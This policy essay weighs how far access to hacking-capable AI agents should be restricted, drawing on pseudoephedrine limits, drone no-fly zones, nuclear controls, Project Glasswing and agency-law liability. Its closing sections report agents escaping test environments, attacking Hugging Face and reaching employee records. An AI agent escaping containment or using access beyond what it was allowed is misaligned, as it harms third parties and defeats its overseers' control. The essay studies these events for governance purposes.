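Cold medicine offers better evidence on purchase limits, because economists have measured the results. Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, can also be used to make methamphetamine. A US law passed in 2006 moved it behind the pharmacy counter, limited each buyer to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, and required identification and a signature in a logbook. Many states had already set their own limits.

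In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), Carlos Dobkin, Nancy Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg compared states that introduced limits at different times. The limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about 36 percent, but the economists found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Larger producers, many of them in Mexico, could supply users who had relied on small local laboratories. The limits still did some good, because home laboratories cause fires and poison the people who live there.

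Dobkin and Nicosia had studied what happened in 1995, when the authorities shut down two large suppliers of the ingredients for methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled, and hospital admissions related to it fell by half. But the price was back to normal within four months, and admissions had nearly returned to their earlier level within 18 months.

Purchase limits therefore did more to stop amateurs than to stop organized suppliers, and even a very effective intervention wore off as suppliers adapted. Limits on agents could well have a similar effect. The limits would still be worthwhile if the main worry were unskilled people committing crimes they could not commit before.

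The restrictions also made things worse for people with colds. Many of the medicines left on the open shelves contained phenylephrine instead of pseudoephedrine, and in 2023 a panel of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded that phenylephrine doesn't work as a decongestant when people swallow it. Customers could buy these medicines believing they would help. The dentist would be in the same position if a safeguard passed the request to a weaker model that missed most of the weak points.

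### Drones with built-in limits

Flying a remote-controlled helicopter used to take a lot of practice. The autopilot on a consumer drone keeps it level, holds its position when the pilot lets go of the controls and can bring it home. It makes up for the pilot's lack of skill, much as an agent makes up for the dentist's lack of knowledge about networks, and it lets people with no training fly near an airport.

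DJI, the Chinese company that makes most consumer drones, began programming no-fly zones into its drones in 2013. The drones used satellite positioning and would not take off inside a prohibited zone or enter one. In January 2015 a government employee lost control of a DJI drone, which crashed on the White House grounds. DJI then released a software update that made central Washington a no-fly zone. As with a hosted agent, the company can change how a drone behaves after selling it, but owners who never install the update keep the old version.

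No US law required these zones. In January 2025 DJI removed them in the United States and replaced them with warnings that pilots can dismiss. DJI said that pilots are responsible for where they fly and that enforcing the law is the regulator's job. Days before the change, a consumer drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles and put it out of service. The collision made the timing look bad, but it also showed that built-in limits had not prevented every dangerous flight.

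The US Federal Aviation Administration has enforced a different measure, called Remote ID, since March 2024. Most drones have to broadcast an identification number, their position and the location of the controller or takeoff point. The broadcast doesn't stop anyone from flying, but it can help the police find the pilot. Recreational drones lighter than 250 grams are generally exempt. Remote ID is more useful against careless pilots than against determined criminals, who can disable the broadcast or build a drone without it.

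A company can remove any safeguard it adopted voluntarily, as DJI did with its no-fly zones. Those zones were also much easier to build than an agent's refusals, because a drone can measure whether it is near a runway, whatever the pilot's reason for flying there. An agent can't use location to distinguish the dentist's network from a stranger's target.

### Nuclear technology as the contrast

Nuclear technology can be used to generate electricity or to build weapons, and governments have controlled it more strictly than any of the other four. The United States first tried to keep the knowledge to itself, and a 1946 law prohibited sharing information about the industrial use of atomic energy with other countries. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. President Kennedy later predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s.

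Only ten countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa later gave them up. Many things helped keep the number low, including alliances, the fear of nuclear war, and international rules. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what they do with their nuclear material. The rules can focus on specific materials because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to make. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts this combination of legal commitments and inspections, along with the similar one for chemical weapons, among the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI.

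Nuclear governance has a mixed record. North Korea built a bomb, and countries with large arsenals continue to modernize them. Vermeer reports that Atoms for Peace, an American program that shared civilian nuclear technology, probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons. But it also produced many of the most important parts of today's controls.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in the severity of its consequences but not in its physics. Fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model is easy to copy once someone releases its weights. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which inspectors could in principle count. But inspectors watching every large data center would not detect someone running a finished model on a few rented machines.

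### Comparing agents with the five technologies

The ratings in this table are rough judgments. Made-to-order DNA and pseudoephedrine have separate rows, as do hosted agents and agents built on open-weight models, because the two in each pair differ in several respects.

| Technology | Scarce physical input | Ease of copying | Visibility of use | Skill still required | Defenders' need for the same tool |
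|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | None | Very easy | Low | Little | High |
| Security-testing software | None | Easy, even for paid products | Low until an attack leaves traces | Moderate | High |
| Made-to-order DNA | The DNA, plus a laboratory | Difficult for most people | Suppliers see orders but not use | High | High among vaccine researchers |
| Pseudoephedrine | The drug | Difficult | Pharmacies see purchases but not use | Some | Low, though patients need it |
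| Consumer drones | The aircraft, which is cheap | Moderate | Fairly high with Remote ID | Little | Moderate, for rescue and policing |
| Nuclear technology | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Very difficult | High under inspection | Very high | Disputed, since some states rely on deterrence |
| Hosted agent | None for the user | Difficult unless someone steals the model | High for the developer | Little | High |
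| Open-weight agent | A capable computer | Very easy | Low | Little, after setup | High |

An open-weight agent resembles encryption software in that, once it is public, anyone can copy it and nobody can take it back or see who is using it. When the United States gave up most of its control over free encryption code in 2000, it asked publishers for little more than an email with the code's web address. Based on this history, Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any measure that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

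The warning applies much less to hosted agents. The developer runs the model on its own computers, so it is in effect involved every time someone uses it. DNA suppliers and pharmacists see what a customer buys but not how the customer uses it, whereas a company that hosts an agent can see each step and end the user's access partway through. This offers little protection if a criminal can switch to an open-weight agent that does the same job.

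An agent can also decline a task because of what the user has said or what it finds along the way, such as a login page with another company's name on it. None of the earlier tools could do this. Metasploit will run an exploit against whatever address the user enters, and a drone with no-fly zones refuses to take off only when its coordinates match a list. An agent may draw the wrong conclusion, users can lie to it, and if its weights are open, they can retrain it until it stops refusing. Even so, its ability to refuse gives regulators an option they lacked in the debates over SATAN and encryption.

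The last column helps explain why some restrictions had much greater drawbacks than others. Hardly anyone needs enriched uranium to be safe from a bomb, so strict controls on it deprive few people of protection. But weak encryption exposed the same public that the export rules were supposed to protect, and the 2015 proposal on intrusion software would have slowed the people who repair flaws. Agents that find weak points in networks belong with these two cases. An agent that helps someone make methamphetamine is closer to the pseudoephedrine case, since defenders have little use for it. The histories therefore support different rules for different tasks, even when the same agent can do them all.

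### Doubts about the analogies

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended studying earlier dual-use technologies, but left open which of their norms apply to AI and whether anyone had handled dual-use concerns well enough to be a model. Researchers have since relied heavily on the nuclear example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and finds that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about global catastrophes and international security. It argues that the nuclear precedent is useful partly because it shows what will not work for AI.

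RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that history should help people examine simple analogies. It points out that major new technologies have prompted calls for international rules since the telegraph, and that the founders of the nuclear order were as uncertain about their technology's future as policymakers now are about AI's. It is obvious today that enriched uranium was the thing to control, but the Americans who tried to keep the science secret in 1946 had not yet settled on that. Regulators of AI agents may also be trying to control the wrong thing without knowing it.

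Vermeer thinks none of the historical models fits AI perfectly, partly because AI is a group of technologies with different risks. He also doubts that AI will produce the kind of agreement that nuclear weapons did. People had seen what happened at Hiroshima, and planners could describe a nuclear war in detail, whereas catastrophes caused by AI were still speculative when he wrote in 2024. Misuse recorded since then, such as data theft from 17 organizations, has made some of the dangers more concrete, but it is unlikely to unite rival governments as the prospect of nuclear war did.

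People can also choose the analogy that supports what they already believe, such as encryption to argue for open models or uranium to argue for inspections. Adding more cases helps only a little, because the five technologies differ in so many ways. Nuclear controls may have lasted because the material is scarce, because few countries wanted a bomb badly enough, or because everyone feared the result, and we can't separate these explanations with only one history. For most of the measures, we also have no good comparison with what would have happened without them. The pseudoephedrine limits are the main exception, since states introduced them at different times.

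The Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar David Collingridge, recurs in several of the histories, and Vermeer discusses it in connection with the internet. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. The dilemma is less severe for hosted agents, because a developer can tighten a safeguard after an attack or loosen one that turns out to block mostly honest users, as Anthropic did with its biology filters. It is more severe for open-weight models than it was for most earlier technologies, because if a released model turns out to be dangerous, people can keep using it even after the developer publishes a safer version.

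## How far should access to capable agents be restricted?

Filters and identity checks govern what people may do with an agent that a company already offers. The company first has to decide whom to offer it to, and in 2026 governments became involved in that decision too. There are several options between keeping a model secret and giving it away:

| Who can use the model | Example from 2026 | What the developer can do about misuse |
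|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | An unreleased research model at Anthropic | Supervise every use |
| Selected organizations | Claude Mythos Preview | Cut off the organization |
| Verified applicants | The tiers for professional security work | Suspend the account |
| The public, with safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | Block requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model |
| Anyone who downloads it | The Chinese models Kimi and GLM | Nothing about existing copies |

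The usual argument for holding back an agent that is good at hacking has three premises:

1. Agents have made attacks cheap.
2. Defenders need time to repair the flaws that agents can find.
3. Nobody can take back a model after releasing it.

According to this argument, defenders should therefore get a dangerous model first, and everyone else should wait until the repairs are done. Each premise is partly true, but none justifies restricting every capable agent.

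### Which attacks have become cheap?

In RAND's retest, an agent solved every hacking challenge for less than $20. More recent models can attack much harder targets. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's unreleased research model found critical flaws in some of the most widely used browsers and operating systems, and built five complete attacks that required little or no action by the victim. Flaws like these could expose even a dental practice that had installed every available update, because no update would fix them yet.

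But the RAND result also weakens the case for restricting newer models. The agent in that test ran on models that anyone could already use, so holding back a newer one would not have protected a practice with an unpatched network. The first premise supports restricting a model only if it lets agents attack targets they couldn't attack before, or makes existing targets much easier to attack.

Experts disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was capable enough to justify restricting access. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it was better than other models at finding software flaws and calls the limited release a fantastic PR move. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, but that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting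 them. Schneier could therefore be right about finding flaws even if Anthropic was right to worry. The ability to exploit flaws helps attackers more than defenders, because defenders can often repair a flaw without building an attack.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) offers another reason for doubt. Of 442 published flaws that VulnCheck, a security company, attributes to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited only two. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. However, the program was meant to get flaws fixed before attackers could use them, so the number could be low either because the flaws were never useful to criminals or because defenders repaired them in time.

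### What defenders did with a head start

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving Mythos Preview to organizations that make or maintain important software. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. By October, the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws of all kinds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

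Finding a flaw is only the beginning. Someone has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is and report it to the people who maintain the software. They have to design a fix and publish it, and then users have to install it. Anthropic scanned open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and tracked how many of its findings got through the early stages:

| Open-source findings as of November 2, 2026 | Number | Share of all findings |
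|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 37,966 | 100% |
| Findings that outside security firms checked | 6,376 | 17% |
| Flaws Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| Flaws Anthropic knows maintainers have fixed | 629 | 1.7% |

The last two counts come from Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. The reported flaws include unchecked ones, because some maintainers asked to receive them.

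VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that this is the number of findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the larger number includes every fix that maintainers have published, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Even by the larger count, maintainers had fixed only about 12 percent of the flaws reported to them.

That percentage probably makes maintainers look slower than they are, because Anthropic sent many of the reports recently. In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. But that average presumably includes only flaws already fixed, so it probably understates how long repairs take. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

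Some of the reports also wasted maintainers' time. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of findings were valid, but KIberblick points out that this covers only the findings outside firms checked, and counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as valid. The developers of curl, a data transfer tool used by a great deal of other software, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck. KIberblick could not confirm these figures, which come from a social media post by curl's lead developer. VulnCheck sells data about flaws and KIberblick runs its own AI scanning service, so both have something to sell or promote.

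Repairs went faster when companies worked on their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a model that was not restricted. These companies could pay engineers to do the repairs and didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept them. Outsiders can't see most of the partners' repairs, so they can't judge how much Glasswing achieved from the open-source figures alone.

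The second premise is therefore correct, but a delay helps only if someone fixes the vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough when it began a wider program for infrastructure and open-source software in October. Another six-month delay would not by itself give curl's developers more hours each day for repairs.

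### What can't be undone?

The third premise is clearly true of open-weight models. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Rescorla adds that methods for removing safeguards keep improving, so a model that seemed safe at release may not stay safe.

Hosted models are different because a company can withdraw them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on government orders in June 2026, days after releasing it. The third premise is therefore a good reason to be cautious about publishing weights, but a much weaker reason to keep the public from using a hosted agent.

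Delaying a release can allow harm, even when the model is open-weight. The developer can still release the model later, which is a real advantage, but some of the harm in the meantime is permanent too. If a thief steals a hospital's records through a security hole that an agent could have found, nobody can make those records private again.

Developers also can't keep a capability from the world by themselves. In May, Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and said no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Less than three weeks later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with the safeguards described earlier. Anthropic had promised to wait for much stronger safeguards, and it may have built them in that time. But a company that judges its own safeguards has a commercial reason to decide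 quickly that they are good enough.

### How much time does the open-weight delay buy?

Restricting a hosted model delays criminals by only a few months if they can then download an equally capable one. In the most recent estimate of that delay among these sources, Rescorla wrote in July 2026 that the best Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones, have historically trailed the leading closed models by about six months to a year.

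If this range holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between October 2026 and April 2027. For Opus 4.6, which was enough for all of RAND's challenges, the period would have begun in the summer of 2026. These dates are rough because the estimate uses a general index of ability, and the delay for hacking could differ. Rescorla notes that, by some measurements, two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, already compete with the leading models on certain tasks. Researchers have also used open-weight models to find and exploit flaws.

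What the delay is worth depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose that they fix half of the remaining flaws every H months, and that attackers get an equally good model L months after the defenders do. The share of flaws still open at that point is

share still open = (1/2)^(L/H)

The repair speeds in this table are invented:

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Still open after 6 months | Still open after 12 months |
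|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 3 months | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% |

The share of flaws still open when a delay ends depends only on the ratio of the delay (L) to the time defenders take to fix half of the flaws (H), so doubling the speed of repair does as much good as doubling the delay. If defenders take six months to fix half of the flaws, a six-month delay leaves half of them open. They could cut that to a quarter by repairing twice as fast or by persuading every rival developer in the world to wait another six months. Paying people to check reports and write fixes is likely to be easier than persuading the rivals.

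The formula overstates how well defenders would do in practice. They tend to fix the easy flaws first, and some old equipment never receives another update. Even if a software maker publishes its fix well within the six-month head start, that doesn't help the dentist's practice if it leaves the fix uninstalled for a year. On the other hand, the formula assumes that attackers will find every flaw that defenders found, which they may not.

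There is some evidence that other people find the same flaws. VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in early November, and thinks this happened because others found and fixed the flaws first. A change in how Anthropic labeled its findings could also explain such a sudden jump. If VulnCheck is right, keeping a list of unfixed flaws secret gives only temporary protection.

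Access to hosted models can also shorten the delay. In a process called distillation, a developer sends another company's model many requests and uses the answers to train its own. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this without permission. According to Rescorla, one of them, Moonshot AI, made more than 3 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, a tiny number compared with the ordinary traffic of a large AI service. It is therefore hard to offer a model to the public and keep competitors from learning from it. A model that only 50 partners can use is much easier to protect, which strengthens the case for a limited first release.

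### Attackers and defenders with the same agents

It isn't obvious whether attackers or defenders would gain more if both had the best agents. Rescorla thinks attackers currently have the advantage and may keep it for some time, because their tools are similar to defenders' and they will often find flaws before defenders can get fixes to users. Rescorla also considers Firefox a misleading example of defensive success, because Mozilla had early access to the model.

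Defenders could do better in the long run. Rescorla cites an argument by Mozilla's Bobby Holley that software contains a finite number of defects, so agents should eventually help developers remove them. This is plausible for a program that seldom changes, but most programs keep changing, and agents now write new code faster than people can review it.

Agents could also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out some common kinds of error. This used to cost too much for most projects, but developers recently used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a tool for running web software, to such a language in under two weeks. Rescorla cautions that people can't easily check that much new code, so nobody knows yet whether large rewrites will make software safer.

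A restriction is therefore most useful during a transition, while old flaws are easy to find and many remain unfixed. If Holley is right, the danger from a given model should decline as people fix the flaws it can find. That suggests reviewing a restriction every few months instead of making it permanent. Anthropic loosened its restrictions in stages. In October, six months after Glasswing began, it opened its most capable models to more security teams (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In the announcement, Anthropic argued that defenders need the most powerful tools too, but it did not tie the change to any measure of how many flaws they had fixed.

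### Who loses when access is narrow?

Advocates of wide access argue that most defenders are not software companies. Glasswing's partners can use Mythos Preview to fix the browser and operating system that a dental practice relies on, which protects the practice without it needing access to the model. But no partner will notice if the practice connects its records server to the guest wireless network, and most won't examine appointment software that a small local firm wrote for a few dozen dentists. Defenders like this practice need an agent they can use themselves, or an affordable service that uses one for them.

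The Claude Security results support this argument. Businesses fixed a lot of flaws with an ordinary public model because people who could change the code had access to it. Anthropic's later public models are more restrictive, and Anthropic says their safeguards block most cyber work. Some of the businesses now have to apply for the help they need.

Restricting a model to prevent hacking also affects people who want it for other purposes. If a government keeps the whole model off the market, a tenant who wants an agent to organize the evidence in a dispute with a landlord loses access too. A filter for hacking requests would hardly affect the tenant. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticize bans on AI-enabled legal advice as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake.

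Another argument for wide access is that restrictions affect only honest people, because criminals will switch to open-weight models. The misuse that Anthropic has recorded suggests this is exaggerated. Thieves went to considerable trouble to steal keys to hosted models, which they probably wouldn't have done if a free download had worked as well. Rescorla points out that attackers who use open-weight models have to supply their own computing power and accept slightly older capabilities. A skilled group can manage that, but it may deter someone with little skill or patience, at least until a version that is easier to use comes out.

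### Who gets to choose?

Restriction also gives power to whoever decides on access. Under Glasswing, Anthropic selected the partners, and a company it left out could have been competing with one that had months to repair its products. Anthropic also keeps at least one model that only its staff can use. People who depend on these decisions have little say in them, even if those making the decisions mean well.

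Publishing the weights removes that power. According to Rescorla, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies that signed a letter arguing that restrictions on open-weight models would harm American innovation. These companies have an interest in the outcome (NVIDIA, for example, sells chips on which people run these models), but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Rescorla adds a security reason for Western developers to keep publishing weights. Chinese laboratories make the most capable open-weight models, and users can't easily verify that a downloaded model has no hidden faults. If Western developers stop publishing weights, customers who need to run a model on their own machines will have to trust Chinese models.

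However, wide access also helps people who are already powerful. Open release takes power away from AI companies but doesn't necessarily give it to ordinary people. A secret police force can download the same weights as a hospital, and it probably has more computers to run them on. Mali's surveillance platform, for example, runs on models installed on its own machines, where no developer can object to how the intelligence service uses them.

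A developer can solve some of the problem without publishing anything, by stating who qualifies for access, deciding on applications by a deadline and letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic's current tiers largely meet the first two conditions, but rejected organizations can only reapply to Anthropic.

### What governments tried in 2026

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New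 De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes these events, concludes that developers now face licensing in practice.

The measures showed that a government can stop a hosted model quickly. The export rules for intrusion software took nearly nine years to settle, while the Commerce Department removed Anthropic's models from the market three days after Fable 5 came out. Sherman (2026) observes in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* that export controls have historically worked far worse on digital goods than on physical ones, but the June order worked because Anthropic ran the models itself and could turn them off.

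Suspending a model for 19 days also does not by itself make anyone safer. The public record doesn't show what defenders repaired during that time. A short suspension can help a developer close a hole in its safeguards, but 19 days is too short for defenders to repair much. By the formula above, if they need three months to fix half of the open flaws, they would fix about 13 percent in 19 days.

The way the government acted also created problems. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress passes a law, developers must expect that the government could suspend their main products with little warning. Customers face the same risk. If a hospital's security staff rely on an agent for defense, a sudden suspension leaves them without it while attackers keep whatever tools they were using. The administration has also made the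 policy harder to judge by refusing to release information about its testing framework, as The Information reported in November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. According to The Next Web, fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the EU set out these powers in advance, developers can read the rules and prepare, but it is too early to tell whether the Commission will use them well.

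The first major cases under the law may not concern misuse by users. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. Even if the Commission wins that argument, the cases would do little to settle whether it should keep a working agent from the public because some users might abuse it.

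A government that wants to delay harmful use of open-weight models has to act before anyone publishes the weights, or control something else that users need. Khawam thinks export controls can still help if they apply at the right points. Chips are one candidate, though controlling them is more effective at slowing the training of new models than at limiting the use of existing ones.

### Preparing for agents that anyone can use

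Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare for misuse instead of relying on keeping the models from malicious users. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They still see some value in restriction, because slowing change can gain valuable time, but they object to treating the delay as the solution.

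Two of them set out their broader view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect people and organizations to adapt more slowly than AI improves, and they expect the pace of adaptation to determine how quickly society changes. Glasswing fits this view well, because the model found flaws much faster than people could repair them.

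But the same observation suggests that defenders are at a disadvantage. A hospital may need a budget, a supplier's approval and a quiet weekend before it can update a critical system, while a lone thief with an agent needs none of these. Criminals face bottlenecks too, such as turning stolen data into money, but slow institutions will tend to hold back defense more than attack. Kapoor and colleagues take this as a reason to reform institutions. It is also a reason to restrict the most dangerous models during the reforms, which could take years. Their November article mainly sets out the agenda of a new research organization, so it doesn't yet show which reforms would work or how fast.

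Rescorla also wants to concentrate on limiting the damage, giving priority to critical systems, such as hospitals and water supplies, and to widely used open-source software with no large company behind it. Many of these have very little money for security, so governments could help by paying for repairs and identifying which need them most. Judging by the Glasswing figures, this kind of help appears to be in the shortest supply.

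A six-month head start is worth less in biology than in software, because scientists can't patch flaws in the human body the way developers patch code. Rescorla thinks defenses against biological and chemical weapons will have to be mostly physical, such as restricting the ingredients or detecting attempts to order dangerous material. Until all suppliers are required to screen their orders, there is a stronger case for keeping the most dangerous biological help from the public, and doing so burdens ordinary users less because few of them need that help.

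For security work, the evidence supports a short delay for models that make new kinds of attack possible, with money and staff to fix flaws during the delay. It doesn't support withholding older abilities that criminals already have. A government or developer that imposes a delay should say what would end it, such as fixing a certain share of the serious flaws, so that people can tell whether the time is being used.

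Some protections don't depend on fixing each flaw before someone exploits it. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, detailed activity logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The dentist could also turn on automatic updates and delete records the practice no longer has to keep. These steps would help against a stranger using any model, including one that hasn't been released yet.

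## Who is responsible for harm an agent does on a user's orders?

Suppose a user tells an agent to break into a dentist's network and copy the patient records. If the user had hired a human hacker, the patients could sue both of them and the police could arrest both. Nobody can sue or arrest an agent, because it is software. That leaves the user, who may be impossible to find, and the companies that built and ran the agent, which didn't intend the theft.

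### How the law treats a human agent

In US law, an agency relationship begins when one person, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain that the agent's authority covers what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, as well as what the principal explicitly says. In their example, a boss tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning, then picks up the phone. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over a $75 one. Whether the assistant had authority to spend that much depends on whether it was reasonable to think the boss would want it.

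The principal bears the consequences of what the agent does within the authority the principal has granted, including mistakes. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, lists four main duties that the agent owes in return: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. The duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. An agent who defrauds an outsider is personally liable even when following orders, and the principal may be liable too. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, a rule called respondeat superior ("let the master answer").

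When a human agent harms someone on another person's orders, the victim can often pursue both people, and the agent has a personal reason to refuse a criminal order. An AI agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose, so making it liable would neither compensate victims nor deter future crimes.

No single company clearly takes the human agent's place. One company may train the model, another may run it and a third may build the product, while the user supplies the instructions. Cheong and colleagues think respondeat superior fits AI badly, because courts decide what falls within an employee's job partly by considering factors such as personal motives, which software doesn't have.

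### Who should answer instead?

The main proposals differ in who pays and what the victim has to prove:

| Proposal | Who would pay | What the victim would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the user as the principal | The user | The agent was acting for the user and within the task |
| Hold developers to a duty of care | The company that built or ran the agent | The company was careless, and this caused the harm |
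| Apply product liability | The company that made or sold the agent | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the harm |
| Impose a duty of loyalty | The company that provides the agent | The company put other interests above the user's |

A Canadian decision supports holding people responsible for what their software does. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honor it. As Desai and Riedl recount, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, and in 2024 a civil tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defense. But a company whose chatbot misinforms a customer is very different from a user whose agent commits a crime.

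Several claims against developers are now before American courts, though they involve chatbots rather than agents. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, Florida's ten-count suit includes claims of negligence and strict liability, under which a defendant can be liable without having been careless. A woman is also suing OpenAI over a stalker who used ChatGPT to write official-looking documents about her and sent them to her family and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* quotes her argument that the volume and speed made the harassment "qualitatively different from ordinary harassment". This is an argument about uplift, so to win it she may have to show what the stalker could have done without ChatGPT.

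Making developers pay for every harm would also affect honest users. Suppose one network inspection in 10,000 leads to a theft that costs the victims $50,000. The company's expected cost is $5 per inspection. If it earns $1 from each, it will lose money unless it charges more or refuses the work, and refusing is simpler when customers pay a flat subscription. If it refuses, the dentist loses the inspection, even if it was worth far more than $5. A duty of care is milder, because a company that took reasonable precautions wouldn't have to pay.

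A duty of loyalty addresses a different problem, which is agents that act against their own users' interests. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. But an agent loyal only to its user would also help that user steal, so any such duty needs the long-standing exception for unlawful orders.

Desai and Riedl would rather have developers use agency law as a list of design goals than apply it directly to software. They also want to limit what agents can do through the interfaces that connect them to online services. For example, an insurer could require the dentist's approval before accepting a dental claim from an agent.

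Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (section 1714.46, FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*). Defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. They can also argue that someone else was at fault, so a user and a developer can still blame each other.

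### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents got out of a test environment in July and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that some agents reached other organizations' employee records, including names and birth dates.

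Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed the safeguards it uses in public versions, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) similarly complained in an August letter to OpenAI that the company had not confirmed that its isolated environment was actually isolated.

In a separate suit, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology alleges that agents had reached the internet by May 26, that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on July 5, and that it resumed testing on July 7 (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face began on July 10. If these dates are right, they strongly support the claim that OpenAI should have seen the danger. Much of the group's account draws on OpenAI's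 technical report and on METR's independent one.

OpenAI replies that California has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but it doesn't help OpenAI argue that the problem was unforeseeable, because a company can be expected to foresee a problem that its whole industry has identified.

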